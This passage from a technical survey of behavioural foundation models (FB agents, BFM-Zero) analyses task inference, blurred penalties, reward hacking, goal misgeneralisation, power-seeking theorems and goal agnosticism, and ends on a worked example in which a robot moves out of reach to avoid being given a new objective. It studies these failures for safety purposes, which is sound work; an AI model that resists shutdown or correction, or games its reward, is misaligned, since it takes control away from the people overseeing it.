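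Work from autumn 2026 removes some of these limits. *I-BFM* adds the position and speed of a box, and its contact with the robot's hands, to the inputs of $F$ and $B$. Rewards can then refer to the box as well as the body. The model carried a box in 94.3% of attempts under normal conditions. After the robot fell, it succeeded in 89.3% of attempts, compared with 1.3% for a planning-based system. The policy also ran on a real G1. But its training data already contained carrying, pushing and kicking, so the tests of these skills do not show that it can handle objects in ways it has not seen. The developers divided each task into phases, such as grasping, carrying and releasing, and wrote a reward for each phase. The system then switches task vectors according to distance, contact and progress.

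Other projects extend different parts of the method. *P-BFM* (2026) lets the policy adapt its movements to the terrain, but its rewards still describe only the body. *BeJEPA* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds control over the robot's position and heading in the world. *Action-Aligned Latent Planning for Versatile Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) trains $F$ for several discount factors and combines it with a planner. *CrossBFM* (2026) shares one set of task vectors among different humanoid bodies.

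A frozen BFM-Zero can also handle objects that its rewards cannot describe, if another program chooses the task vectors. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues, 2026) showed this in simulation. The robot crossed a hurdle, lifted a shutter and went under it, and opened a door while carrying a cube, although BFM-Zero had never trained with objects.

Their program specifies each task as a series of physical results, such as gripping the cube, lifting it and pressing the door handle. It proposes small changes to the joint commands, $\Delta u$, then calculates a change in the task vector that should produce them:

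$$\Delta z = J^\top\left(JJ^\top + \lambda^2 I\right)^{-1}\Delta u .$$

Here $J$ describes how each joint command changes with each number in the task vector, and $\lambda$ discourages large changes that would have little effect. The program simulates many candidates, runs the best one briefly and searches again. Over ten runs, this method completed more of each task than searching task vectors or joint commands alone.

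The program was given the exact state of the simulated objects, which a real robot would have to estimate, so the result does not show that a G1 can open doors this way. However, it shows that a sequence of task vectors can produce behaviour that nobody could request from BFM-Zero with a single reward, so testing the model only with rewards would miss some of what it can do.

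## Does the agent pursue what the specifier meant?

The specifier writes down what they want as a reward, task inference condenses the reward into a short list of numbers called a task vector, and the policy turns the vector into actions. In any reinforcement learning, the reward can fail to capture what the specifier meant. The condensing step is specific to agents like FB, and it can change the objective even if the reward is exactly right.

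### What survives in the task vector

An FB agent responds only to $r_B$, the weighted sum of features closest to the reward, and treats the rest of the reward as zero. Touati and Ollivier prove that if $F$ fits a given $B$ perfectly, the policy is optimal for $r_B$. The agent may therefore competently pursue a different objective from the one the specifier wrote.

In the three-state environment, suppose $s_1$ holds a prize worth 3 and $s_2$ is a forbidden state with a penalty of 1, so the reward is $(0,3,-1)$. The shortened $B$ from before gives $s_1$ and $s_2$ the same features. If the states are equally common in the data, the closest fit assigns both the average of 3 and −1, and the agent optimises $(0,1,1)$. With a discount factor of 0.5, it predicts a value of 2 for going to either state. It is therefore indifferent between the prize and the forbidden state, although their true values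 are 6 and −2.

Touati and Ollivier also bound the loss from this kind of misfit:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s |r(s) - r_B(s)| .$$

Here the fit is off by 2 at both $s_1$ and $s_2$, so the bound is 8. An agent that goes to $s_2$ gets −2 instead of 6, a loss of exactly 8.

The specifier might respond by raising the penalty:

| Reward as written | Reward as fitted | What the agent does at $s_0$ |
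|---|---|---|
| $(0,3,-1)$ | $(0,1,1)$ | Goes to $s_1$ or $s_2$ |
| $(0,3,-3)$ | $(0,0,0)$ | Scores every action 0 |
| $(0,3,-5)$ | $(0,-1,-1)$ | Stays, and gives up the prize |

No penalty makes the agent take the prize and avoid the forbidden state. The penalty needed to keep the agent out also depends on the data. If $s_1$ is nine times as common as $s_2$, the fitted score for the original reward is $0.9 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 1 = 2.6$, and the penalty must exceed 27 to keep the agent out of $s_2$. Developers have good reasons to record few dangerous states, but doing so makes the penalties for those states count less.

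In larger environments, two states rarely have identical features, but a short task vector still blurs local detail. This is because $F^\top B$ approximates the successor measure, which adds up the agent's movements over many steps and is therefore dominated by patterns that persist over many steps. If a pattern of scores shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ when we replace each state's score with the average score of the states that follow it, its weight in the successor measure is $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$. With a discount factor of 0.98, a pattern that doesn't fade has a weight of 50, one that fades by a tenth per step has a weight of 8.5, and one that vanishes after a single step has a weight of 1. The best approximation with room for only $d$ patterns keeps those with the largest weights, so it is likely to keep "the north side is better than the south side" and lose "this one tile is forbidden".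 Touati and Ollivier offer this as an intuition, because they have no proof that FB training, which shares one $B$ among many policies, ends up with these patterns.

The lost detail also doesn't make the agent more careful. In the example, the reward $(0,1+x,1-x)$ produces the same task vector for every $x$, including $x = 1{,}000$, where $s_2$ is a disaster. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, proves that the policy with the highest expected return for a task vector is the one that is optimal for the average of all the rewards that share it. If positive and negative values of $x$ are equally likely, they cancel, and the agent goes in. Ollivier calls such policies "sharp" because they head straight for the state with the highest average reward and stay there if they can.

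Ollivier considers an extreme case with a single feature, a discount factor close to 1 and an environment where the agent can reach any state and stay there. For a broad class of random rewards, Ollivier shows that with the best possible feature, the agent's behaviour depends on the reward at just two states. The agent goes to whichever has the higher reward, so a penalty anywhere else has no effect. One remedy Ollivier proposes is to penalise variation in performance across rewards as well as low average performance, which would spread the agent's time over more states.

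A longer task vector keeps more detail, but the specifier has to supply more information. When the specifier estimates a vector of length $d$ from $N$ scored states, Touati and Ollivier's bound on the resulting loss grows with $\sqrt{d/N}$. Other things being equal, a vector ten times as long needs ten times as many scored states for the same guarantee.

### A better way to choose the task vector

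Least-squares regression chooses $z$ only by how well the fitted reward matches the written one. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, argue that this is only half of the problem. They bound the loss by a product of two errors:

$$\text{loss} \le \|\Delta M\|_1 \,\|\Delta r\|_\infty .$$

The first factor measures how far the agent's visits to each state differ from those of an optimal policy. The second is the largest error in the fitted reward. In the prize example, the largest error is 2. If the agent goes to $s_2$, it spends two discounted steps too few in $s_1$ and two too many in $s_2$, so the first factor is 4 and the bound is again 8. If it happens to choose $s_1$, the first factor is 0 and it loses nothing, even though the fitted reward is just as wrong.

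Nobody knows an optimal policy's visits in advance, so Tu and colleagues use a substitute. Their method, BLS, sorts the scored states into a high-reward set $G$ and a low-reward set $N$. It starts from the regression answer $z_{\text{LS}}$ and adjusts $z$ to reduce

$$\log\sum_{s \in G} e^{-\varphi(s)^\top z} + \log\sum_{s \in N} e^{\varphi(s)^\top z} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\varphi(s)^\top z - \varphi(s)^\top z_{\text{LS}}\right)^2\right].$$

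The first term raises the lowest fitted scores in $G$, and the second lowers the highest ones in $N$. The third keeps the fitted rewards close to those from regression. The search takes about a second, needs no further interaction with the environment and leaves the trained networks unchanged.

They tested it on nine maze and object-handling tasks with five kinds of features. These are the average success rates when the agent receives the state directly:

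| Features | Least squares | BLS |
|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0% | 18.0% |
| ICVF | 25.8% | 28.3% |
| HILP | 31.1% | 39.1% |
| FB | 40.8% | 44.8% |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6% | **45.3%** |

With images instead of states, the gains ranged from 0.1 to 6 percentage points. BLS also improved performance on 18 of 20 simulated control tasks and 42 of 45 humanoid tasks where many states carry a reward, though usually by less. But in one large ant maze, FB's success rate fell from 51.5% to 45.7% with BLS.

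The clearest result comes from varying the length of the task vector while keeping the number of scored states fixed. With HILP features in an ant maze, regression succeeded 74.3% of the time with a 50-number vector and 9.2% with a 500-number vector, while BLS succeeded 87.7% and 79.6% of the time. So the model with the longer vector, like the 1,024-number version of BFM-Zero, contained good policies, but regression failed to find them.

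However, BLS only changes $z$, so it cannot separate states with identical features, because $\varphi(s_1)^\top z$ equals $\varphi(s_2)^\top z$ for every $z$. In the prize example, $s_1$ is in $G$ and the other two states are in $N$. The first two terms fall as the fitted score of the prize rises relative to $s_0$, so reducing these terms would make the forbidden state more attractive as well.

The sorting also discards the size of a penalty. States with scores of 0 and −1,000 can both land in $N$, where the new terms treat them the same, and only the link to the regression answer preserves any difference. Tu and colleagues measured success and total reward, which do not show how well BLS preserves a rare, severe penalty.

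### From task vector to behaviour

A good task vector can still lead to the wrong behaviour if $F$ or the policy network is inaccurate. Touati and Ollivier show that the loss in performance depends on the predictions from $F^\top B$ for actions one step away from the optimal path, because the agent leaves that path only when a deviation looks at least as good. Errors about distant places the agent would never approach do no harm. But a developer who doesn't know the objective cannot know the optimal path, so all the predictions have to be good.

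Behaviour can also change abruptly when the reward barely changes. Touati and Ollivier give the example of two actions, one worth 1 and the other slightly less. If the second becomes worth slightly more than the first, the best possible return hardly changes, but the agent may now visit completely different states. An agent that chooses the wrong action loses little reward, but the choice can still matter to the specifier. Suppose a robot has two routes to a kitchen with nearly equal reward, and one crosses a wet floor that the reward doesn't account for. A small error in the task vector could then decide which route the robot takes. BFM-Zero's five different poses for one reward about wrist height are a harmless example of this sensitivity.

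### Rewards the agent can only discover by acting

Regression needs scored states before the agent starts moving. Sometimes there are none, for example when a person judges the behaviour as it happens or when the reward depends on electricity prices. Touati and Ollivier solved this by running the exploration policy again and recording the rewards. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (June 2026) points out that this is slow if the only exploration policy is random movement, and proposes letting the pretrained agent explore instead.

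At each step, the algorithm estimates the task vector from the rewards so far, $\hat z_t$, and then runs the policy for the vector

$$z_t = \arg\max_z\; \psi(S_t,z)^\top \hat z_t + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sqrt{\psi(S_t,z)^\top V_t^{-1}\,\psi(S_t,z)} .$$

The first term is the reward the policy should collect if the current estimate is right. The second is a bonus for visiting features that the agent knows little about, and $\beta_t$ sets its size. The matrix $V_t$ records what the agent has seen. If each feature marks one area of a room, $V_t$ is essentially a count of visits to each area. A policy that would spend 10 discounted steps in an area with 100 past visits gets a bonus of $\sqrt{\beta_t} \times 10/\sqrt{100} = \sqrt{\beta_t}$. If it would spend the same 10 steps in an area with 4 past visits, the bonus is $\sqrt{\beta_t} \times 10/\sqrt{4} = 5\sqrt{\beta_t}$. As the counts rise, the bonuses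 shrink and the agent settles on its best estimate.

This directs exploration towards differences the agent can act on. An agent whose features cover position but not speed doesn't waste time trying different speeds. So far the method is a proof of concept on a 9 × 9 grid. Searching for the best $z$ by gradient descent was unstable, so the researchers sampled random vectors and chose among those. An earlier method, in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025), also favours uncertain options. It picks the vector that would do best under the most favourable reward still consistent with the observations.

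Both methods suit preferences where mistakes do little harm, such as how fast a robot should walk. They are a poor way to communicate prohibitions, because the agent discovers a penalty by incurring it, and the bonus attracts it most to the places it knows least. If a robot is supposed to avoid the stairs but has never been near them, the bonus would give it a reason to go there.

### Instructions in words

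Most people would rather give an instruction than write a reward. Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLZero*, get from a sentence to a task vector in three stages:

1. A video model generates a short clip of the agent doing what the sentence describes.
2. For each frame, a program finds the most similar image in the agent's own recordings and takes the state stored with it. It compares several consecutive frames at a time, because a single image doesn't show speed.
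3. The program averages the features of those states to get the task vector, as it would for a demonstration.

The RLZero paper tested 25 instructions on four simulated bodies, including "do lunges" and "walk using three legs". GPT-4o compared clips of each method with clips from a baseline and preferred RLZero 83.2% of the time. The best competitor, GenRL, won 76.8% of its comparisons, but it takes three to five hours to train a new policy for each instruction, while RLZero takes about 25 seconds. The 83.2% is not a success rate, because a win means only that GPT-4o judged the behaviour to match the instruction better than the baseline did.

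The chain adds two places where the meaning can change. For "raise hand while standing in place", the video model failed to produce a suitable clip. The image search sometimes matched the background instead of the body, or confused the walker's head with its legs, which look almost the same. The specifier can check the clip and the matched images before the agent moves. Sikchi and colleagues also tried a shortcut that maps the words directly to a task vector, which leaves the specifier nothing to check. On the walker, the shortcut won 65.7% of comparisons, compared with 91.4% for the full chain.

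This scheme handles prohibitions poorly. If someone asks a robot to cross the room without stepping on the rug, the clip may show a path around the rug. But the task vector rewards the states in the clip and contains no explicit penalty for stepping on the rug.

Sikchi and colleagues argue that imitation avoids the loopholes of written rewards, since only one pattern of state visits matches the clip exactly. That is true of exact matching, but their fast method, like Pirotta and colleagues' simplest one, gives more reward to states that are more common in the clip. If a clip shows a raised arm 60% of the time and a lowered arm 40% of the time, and both are equally common in the data, the agent earns the most reward by holding its arm up all the time.

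### Writing the wrong reward

An agent is *reward hacking* when it earns a high reward in a way its specifier didn't want. In one well-known case, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object placed itself between the object and the camera, and the model that scored it mistakenly gave it a high score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gave the first formal definition. Under this definition, a written reward (the *proxy*) is *hackable* if it and the true reward rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders.

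The owner of a cleaning robot values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the robot is rewarded only for cleaning the attic, it will choose that over cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would rather have those two rooms clean. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom still omits the kitchen, but it never reverses the owner's ranking.

Such safe omissions are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, two rewards are safe from hacking only if they rank all policies identically or one of them scores all policies equally. A policy's return is the time it spends in each state multiplied by the reward there, summed over all states. An agent that can randomise can adjust those times slightly in any feasible direction, so unless the rewards meet one of those two conditions, some adjustment raises the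 return under one reward and lowers it under the other.

If the agent has only a finite set of policies, there are always some safe proxies that differ from the true reward. A zero-shot agent has a restricted set of policies, but the specifier's reward is not guaranteed to be one of the safe proxies. The definition of hackability is also strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A reward counts as hackable even if the agent would never find the policies that expose the problem.

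*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as optimising a proxy that correlates with the true reward and ending up with less true reward than some base policy. In its traffic simulation, the base policy is typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a closely related definition and proves that, under its assumptions, the rewards it repairs with feedback are not hackable by that definition.

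This definition also applies inside a retargetable agent, where the fitted reward is a proxy for the written one. In the prize example, an agent that acts at random earns 1.6 on average, while one that optimises the fitted reward $(0,1,1)$ and breaks the tie the wrong way earns −2. That counts as reward hacking even though the specifier wrote the right reward.

Specifiers can also leave the scoring to a model that watches the robot, but current models give scores that are too high. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three of them with human judges on videos of real robots. The models' rankings of two pick-and-place attempts matched people's 72–77% of the time. For tool use, the match fell to 52–62%, where guessing would give 50%. In one video, the robot was told to put a lid on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models kept raising the score.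 A task vector built from such scores would reward the collision along with the rest of the movement. Tian and colleagues attribute the errors to training data with too few failures, and found that showing one of the models videos of real failures improved its judgements.

### Does instant correction help?

If a retargetable agent does something unwanted, the specifier can change the reward and try again within seconds. But ordinary training gives people time to notice a bad reward before the agent acts on it. No experiment seems to have compared these effects, so both arguments are inferences.

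Besides being fast, a zero-shot agent has less opportunity to discover a peculiar loophole, because it selects a policy it has already learned instead of spending millions of steps looking for ways to raise this particular reward. Skalse and colleagues describe cases in which the true reward rises with the proxy for a while, then suddenly collapses as training continues. Blurring may even help. If a faulty sensor gives 10 points in one rare state, that bonus can drop out of the task vector as easily as a penalty can, though broad mistakes, such as rewarding only the attic, would remain in it.

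The disadvantage is that the robot can act before anyone has checked how it will behave. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. Ordinary training includes at least the first step by default, often in a simulator. Trying a task vector in simulation first also takes little effort, but the method doesn't require it, and someone who has downloaded a policy may not have a simulator of their own home or factory.

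Correcting the reward also has limits. In the prize example, the specifier might see the agent enter $s_2$ and immediately raise the penalty, but $s_2$ is absorbing, so the agent can never leave. Even before the first attempt, no new reward would have made the agent choose the prize and avoid the forbidden state. Checking the fitted reward at the most important states would have helped. The fitted reward at $s_2$ is 1, but the specifier wrote −1, and a program can detect this mismatch without moving the robot.

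Instant retargeting probably helps when mistakes are visible and reversible, such as an awkward gait. But when the harm is rare and irreversible, it removes a delay that might have prevented the first accident.

### When training instils the wrong aim

In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent learns the wrong goal even though the reward can be correct. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. It might learn to approach red things instead. Both goals earn the same reward in training, so nobody notices the error until the agent meets a white door next to a red cupboard. Since the reward was already correct, the agent would need different training, not a different reward.

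A zero-shot agent doesn't train on the specifier's goal, so it cannot learn the wrong goal in quite this way. But the same ambiguity could enter through its features. If every door in the data is red, $B$ may respond to the colour instead of the door, and a specifier who later rewards doors would also reward red cupboards. This error could affect every objective that involves doors.

Such an error would be harder to detect than a blurred penalty, which a specifier can find by comparing the fitted reward with the written one on recorded states. A feature for "red" fits a reward for doors perfectly on those states, so the mistake shows only in situations that the data don't contain.

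## Does an agent with no fixed objective have dangerous tendencies of its own?

Blurred penalties and badly written rewards cause different problems for different objectives, but many unrelated objectives could also lead to the same dangerous behaviour. A robot that fetches coffee and a robot that guards a door can both earn reward only while they are running, so both might have a reason to prevent a shutdown. Philosophers and AI researchers call this idea *instrumental convergence*. If it holds for most objectives, an agent with no objective of its own could still behave in predictable ways once someone gives it one. The LessWrong author porby is more hopeful about another kind of system, which has no goal of its own and so no reason to seek anything.

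### Counting the objectives that favour staying on

*Power* has an exact definition in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Informally, it is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, writes the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_r\left[V_r^*(s) - r(s)\right].$$

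Here $V_r^*(s)$ is the maximum discounted reward an agent can collect from $s$ onwards under reward $r$, and the expectation averages over possible rewards. The formula subtracts $r(s)$ because power concerns the future, and the fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

In the three-state environment, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in $s_1$ can only stay there, so its power is the average of one random number, 0.5. An agent in $s_0$ can stay or move to either of the other states, so it can pick the highest of three random numbers, which averages 0.75. Both states have the same average reward, so the agent in $s_0$ has more power because it has more options.

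Turner and colleagues proved that optimal policies tend to keep options open. Suppose two actions lead to separate sets of possible futures, and the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one. The action that leads to the larger set is then optimal for at least as many rewards as the other. Shutdown usually leads to a single future, so avoiding it is optimal for most rewards. Their proof covers only optimal policies, and they make no claim about when AI systems might seek power on a large scale.

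Turner and Tadepalli showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that an agent can tend to seek power without being optimal, as long as changing a parameter can redirect its decisions. Suppose a robot can end the day switched off, or running in the kitchen, the hall or the garage. Its parameter is a list of four utilities, one for each outcome, and it picks the outcome with the highest utility. The next table starts with a list that makes the robot choose to be off, then swaps the utility of "off" with each of the others.

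| Version | Off | Kitchen | Hall | Garage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | **10** | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Swap off and kitchen | 6 | **10** | 3 | 0 |
| Swap off and hall | 3 | 6 | **10** | 0 |
| Swap off and garage | 0 | 6 | 3 | **10** |

There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four outcomes, and "off" gets the 10 in six of them. Each of those six can be rearranged into three assignments in which the robot stays on. No assignment appears twice, so 18 of the 24 favour staying on.

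The full set of 24 is the *orbit* of the original parameter. In general, write $f(A \mid \theta)$ for the probability that a decision procedure with parameter $\theta$ picks an outcome from the set $A$. The procedure is *$n$-retargetable* from $A$ to $B$ if, for every $\theta$ that favours $A$, there are $n$ permutations that each make it favour $B$. The procedure must accept all the permuted parameters, and different permutations must never produce the same one, even from different starting points. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem states that in every orbit,

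$$\#\{\theta' : f(B\mid\theta') > f(A\mid\theta')\} \;\ge\; n \cdot \#\{\theta' : f(A\mid\theta') > f(B\mid\theta')\}.$$

The proof counts parameters in the same way as the table. Each parameter that favours $A$ yields $n$ parameters that favour $B$, with no duplicates. In the robot example, $n = 3$ and the ratio is exactly 18 to 6.

The theorem does not require the agent to be rational. A robot that always picked the outcome with the lowest utility would also stay on in 18 of the 24 orderings. A robot that picked an outcome at random would stay on three times out of four, whatever the utilities. The theorem does not cover a robot that always switches itself off, because no change of parameter can redirect it.

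### Why capable agents are easier to redirect

An agent can only be redirected to outcomes it knows how to reach. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms full of traps and collects keys, swords and other items. They consider a reward that gives a fixed number of points for each item the player holds at the end.

DQN, the standard method from the FB experiments, never learns to leave the first room, so changing the points for each item cannot send it elsewhere. Suppose a better algorithm can also explore the next three rooms, where there is a sword. If it stays in the first room because the key there is worth more than the sword, swapping the two items' point values makes it leave. If the agent can carry both items, as the paper allows, it should leave under either scoring. Go-Explore, which is designed to explore thoroughly,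 can reach far more of the game, and Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be even easier to redirect.

They suggest that this holds widely, because impressive algorithms can often learn many different tasks. If so, the ability that makes an agent useful also strengthens the tendency in the theorem. They support their suggestion with semi-formal arguments about what each algorithm can explore, without new training runs.

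The tendency concerns outcomes and can disappear if the parameter only affects individual actions. Suppose the player dies unless its first move is down. Four of the five possible moves are fatal, so an agent that scored moves directly would usually die. An agent that scored final game screens would usually move down, because it can reach many more screens if it survives than if it dies. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination. An FB agent is more like the second driver, because its objective scores states rather than moves.

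### Applying the theorem to a task vector

In Turner and Tadepalli's main examples, the parameter is the reward that a developer gives to a training process, and each reward trains a different agent. They treat retargetability as a property of the process and power-seeking as a property of the agents it produces. In an FB agent, the parameter is the task vector, and a single trained agent accepts any task vector. Neither paper discusses FB, but the theorem applies to any procedure that meets its conditions.

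An exact FB agent can meet them. In the three-state environment with a three-number $B$, rearranging the rewards rearranges the task vector in the same way. Suppose $s_2$ represents being switched off, and the three rewards are 10, 4 and 0 in some order. The agent goes to the state with the highest reward, so it switches off in two of the six orderings.

Compression can break this pattern. With the shortened $B$ from before, $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same features, so both get a fitted reward equal to the average of their two rewards. The agent leaves $s_0$ whenever that average is higher than the reward for staying, which happens in four of the six orderings. It is then indifferent between $s_1$ and $s_2$, so its choice depends on how it breaks ties. If it always picks $s_2$, it switches off in four orderings instead of two, and if it always picks $s_1$, it never switches off. The theorem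 no longer applies because swapping the rewards of $s_1$ and $s_2$ doesn't change what the agent does. So for a robot with a short task vector, we can't use the theorem to tell how strong the tendency is, or even its direction.

The training data matter too. If no recording shows someone switching the robot off, $F$ cannot learn from the data that shutdown ends the reward, so training does not push the policy to avoid it. But a humanoid's data include many falls. A robot on the floor can reach few other poses quickly, so most task vectors should favour staying upright, which is a harmless case of the same tendency.

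Turner has since criticised this line of work, calling its focus on optimal policies a red herring for alignment. The 2022 paper had already warned in a footnote that rewards change a network during training but don't ensure that the trained network will pursue reward in new situations. This warning applies less to FB agents because they still receive the encoded reward as an input after training, whereas an ordinary agent no longer needs its reward and may have learned to pursue something else. The more accurate an FB agent's networks are, the closer it comes to optimising the fitted reward.

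*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Krakovna and Kramar, addresses ordinary trained agents. Many reward functions agree on everything in the training data but differ elsewhere, and the agent could have learned any of them. Krakovna and Kramar take one that would make the agent accept shutdown in a new situation, and swap the rewards for shutdown and for a state that the agent can keep returning to. The new function still matches the training data, but an agent that learned it would avoid shutdown.

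For example, suppose shutdown gives a reward of 5 once, working gives 0.2 at every step, and the discount factor is 0.9. Working forever is worth $0.2 \times 10 = 2$, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the two rewards makes working worth 50 and shutdown 0.2, so the agent works. But if the agent already prefers working, a swap may not change its choice. If working gives 5 per step and shutdown gives 1, the agent works, and it still works after a swap, because a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total, more than the 5 from shutdown. This asymmetry requires a high discount factor and a shutdown reward that comes only once. If the off state gave its reward at every step, as $s_1$ and $s_2$ do in the three-state environment, neither option would have an advantage.

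An FB agent cannot have a hidden goal of this kind, because two rewards that agree on all the recorded states give the same task vector. Goal misgeneralisation could still arise from how the agent's features extend to new states, which remains uncertain.

### Do specifiers choose objectives this way?

The theorem gives every permutation equal weight, but Thorstad objects that people don't choose objectives by shuffling numbers. In one example, someone values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would produce a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would produce many more permutations that favour crime. But the person is no more likely to commit a crime because these permutations exist. Thorstad argues that a capable AI that learned its values from reasonable training would be just as unlikely to end up with an arbitrary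 permutation.

That argument applies only partly to a retargetable agent. The agent does not learn its objective over a long period, and a specifier can replace one permutation with another in seconds. But how often dangerous objectives arise still depends on what specifiers request, which the theorem does not describe.

Researchers have rewarded humanoids for things like walking, crouching or raising an arm, all of which require the robot to be on. Real specifiers therefore probably favour staying on even more often than 18 times out of 24, because people seldom use a robot just to have it switched off. But a robot that needs to be on would stop people from switching it off only if it also knew how to and expected to gain reward by doing so.

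The count also depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. If the designers of the four-outcome robot replaced "off" with five harmless idle states, there would be eight outcomes, and five-eighths of the orderings would favour idling. Thorstad's version is Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most objectives favour entering it.

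Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the theorem with two choices. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger has an easy fix. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would see all those idle states as much the same, but then counting states is not a good guide to behaviour. The second choice is more plausible, and its reasoning applies to specifiers too. Someone who wants coffee would score every idle state 0, however many there were.

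Thorstad also distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent would pursue power at any cost. Money would help most people, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. An FB agent gives no weight to other people or the law unless the specifier's reward includes them or the developer has trained the agent to consider them.

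Thorstad also argues that advanced AI may understand what people mean. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But Thorstad accepts that rewards could easily go badly wrong if people had to write them as simple formal rules. FB agents usually receive their objectives in that form, so this argument is weakest for them.

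Even if instrumental convergence is true, it may predict little about a particular agent. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that in many situations, options can't be clearly ranked by power, so knowing that an agent tends to seek power does not reveal what it will do. According to the paper, predictions should be better for agents that have a chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power. The current FB robots have no such chance, and BFM-Zero's short horizon gives it little reason to gather resources for later.

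### Why "goal agnostic" means something else

In a *FAQ* on goal agnosticism, porby sets two conditions for a goal-agnostic system:

- If someone samples its behaviour at random, the chance of finding a dangerously capable optimiser that resists correction is negligible. By this porby means far below 0.1%, closer to the chance of guessing a text from its cryptographic fingerprint.
- Nobody can describe it as having unconditional preferences about the outside world. Its only preferences concern which outputs should follow which inputs.

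An agent with no fixed objective would not gather resources or avoid shutdown by default, because it has no goal that those steps would serve. The main candidates for such an agent are models that predict text. They can imitate a character with goals, but porby distinguishes the character from the model that produces it.

To show why both conditions matter, porby imagines two programs. InertBot does nothing, and DevilBot works towards the worst possible outcome. A machine that contains both, with a switch to choose between them, meets the second condition because turning it on does not commit it to any goal. But it fails the first, because one of the two switch positions runs DevilBot. A language model's prompt is also like a switch, but in porby's comparison it has $10^{500}$ positions, and only one of them runs DevilBot.

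A goal-agnostic system, in porby's sense, does not directly optimise any goal about the outside world. In the FAQ, porby answers "Nope!" to the question of whether the term means an optimiser "that can have its goal swapped arbitrarily". An FB agent directly optimises a goal about the outside world as soon as it receives a task vector, so porby's reassurance does not apply to it unchanged.

The FB part of the agent does well on the second condition, because reversing the signs in the task vector reverses the reward, so no preference holds for every input. However, Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero also have a mild unconditional preference for human-like movement, which is built in and applies whatever the task vector is. Porby might accept this kind of preference, since according to the FAQ some systems with unconditional preferences are close enough to the ideal.

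The first condition is harder to meet. Most random outputs of a language model are not attempts to optimise anything in the world, which is why DevilBot is so rare. Almost every random task vector, by contrast, makes an FB agent try to maximise some reward. BFM-Zero may still meet the condition, because a robot that can walk and crouch is not a dangerously capable optimiser, but that protection would weaken as its abilities improved.

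In the discussion below the FAQ, a reader proposed a planner whose scoring rule the user fills in, which is close to a retargetable agent. The respondent said a version of it might qualify but would probably need extra constraints, because a user could choose a bad scoring rule. The respondent added that such a planner works on states of the world by default, unlike a language model that has only learned to predict text.

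The FAQ also considers how a text predictor could become dangerous. The route porby finds most likely is that training produces an internal optimiser that is trivial to retarget, and its target then changes from prediction to something else. porby strongly doubts this would happen, partly because training may not favour such an optimiser. FB training builds an easily retargeted optimiser on purpose, although its target comes from the specifier.

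porby is optimistic largely because the training data is broad. A model that predicts both chess players and players of antichess, where the aim is to lose all your pieces, cannot favour winning or losing in every game. The more kinds of agents it learns to predict, the fewer preferences could apply to all of them. FB training is similarly broad, because the agent practises task vectors that point in all directions.

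But objectives with nothing in common can still be pursued by the same means. In the four-outcome example, every outcome has the same average utility, 4.75, across all 24 orderings, yet staying on is the better choice under 18 of them. So porby can be right that a broadly trained system has no goal of its own, while Turner and Tadepalli are right that most of the goals someone might give it lead to similar choices.

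### Would the agent resist a new objective?

One reply to these concerns is that a retargetable agent does nothing purposeful until someone sets its task vector. This is largely true of an FB agent, because if every number in $z$ is zero, $F^\top z$ gives every action a score of 0 and there is no objective to pursue. But once the specifier supplies a task vector, the agent keeps optimising that objective until someone replaces it or stops the agent. porby regards misuse of goal-agnostic systems as an extreme concern, and doesn't claim that they are safe regardless of who uses them.

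Whether someone can replace the objective is therefore important. After describing the switch to DevilBot, porby adds, "It probably won't let you switch it back." The usual argument is that an agent given a new objective would stop working towards the old one, which is a loss by the old objective's standards, so an agent that foresees the change has a reason to prevent it.

Standard FB training does not teach the agent to foresee that someone might change its $z$. $F$ describes a future in which the agent follows the policy for $z$ forever, so preventing a change earns no reward. This follows from the training rule, and no published experiment seems to have tested it on a robot.

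For example, a robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it works under its current objective, with a discount factor of 0.9. A person is about to give it a new objective, and pursuing that would earn nothing under the current one. The robot can keep working, or it can spend two unrewarded steps moving out of the person's reach and then resume work.

| What the robot predicts | Value of carrying on | Value of moving away | Choice |
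|---|---|---|---|
| It will follow its current policy forever | **10** | 8.1 | Carries on |
| The person will take over at once if it stays | 0 | **8.1** | Moves away |

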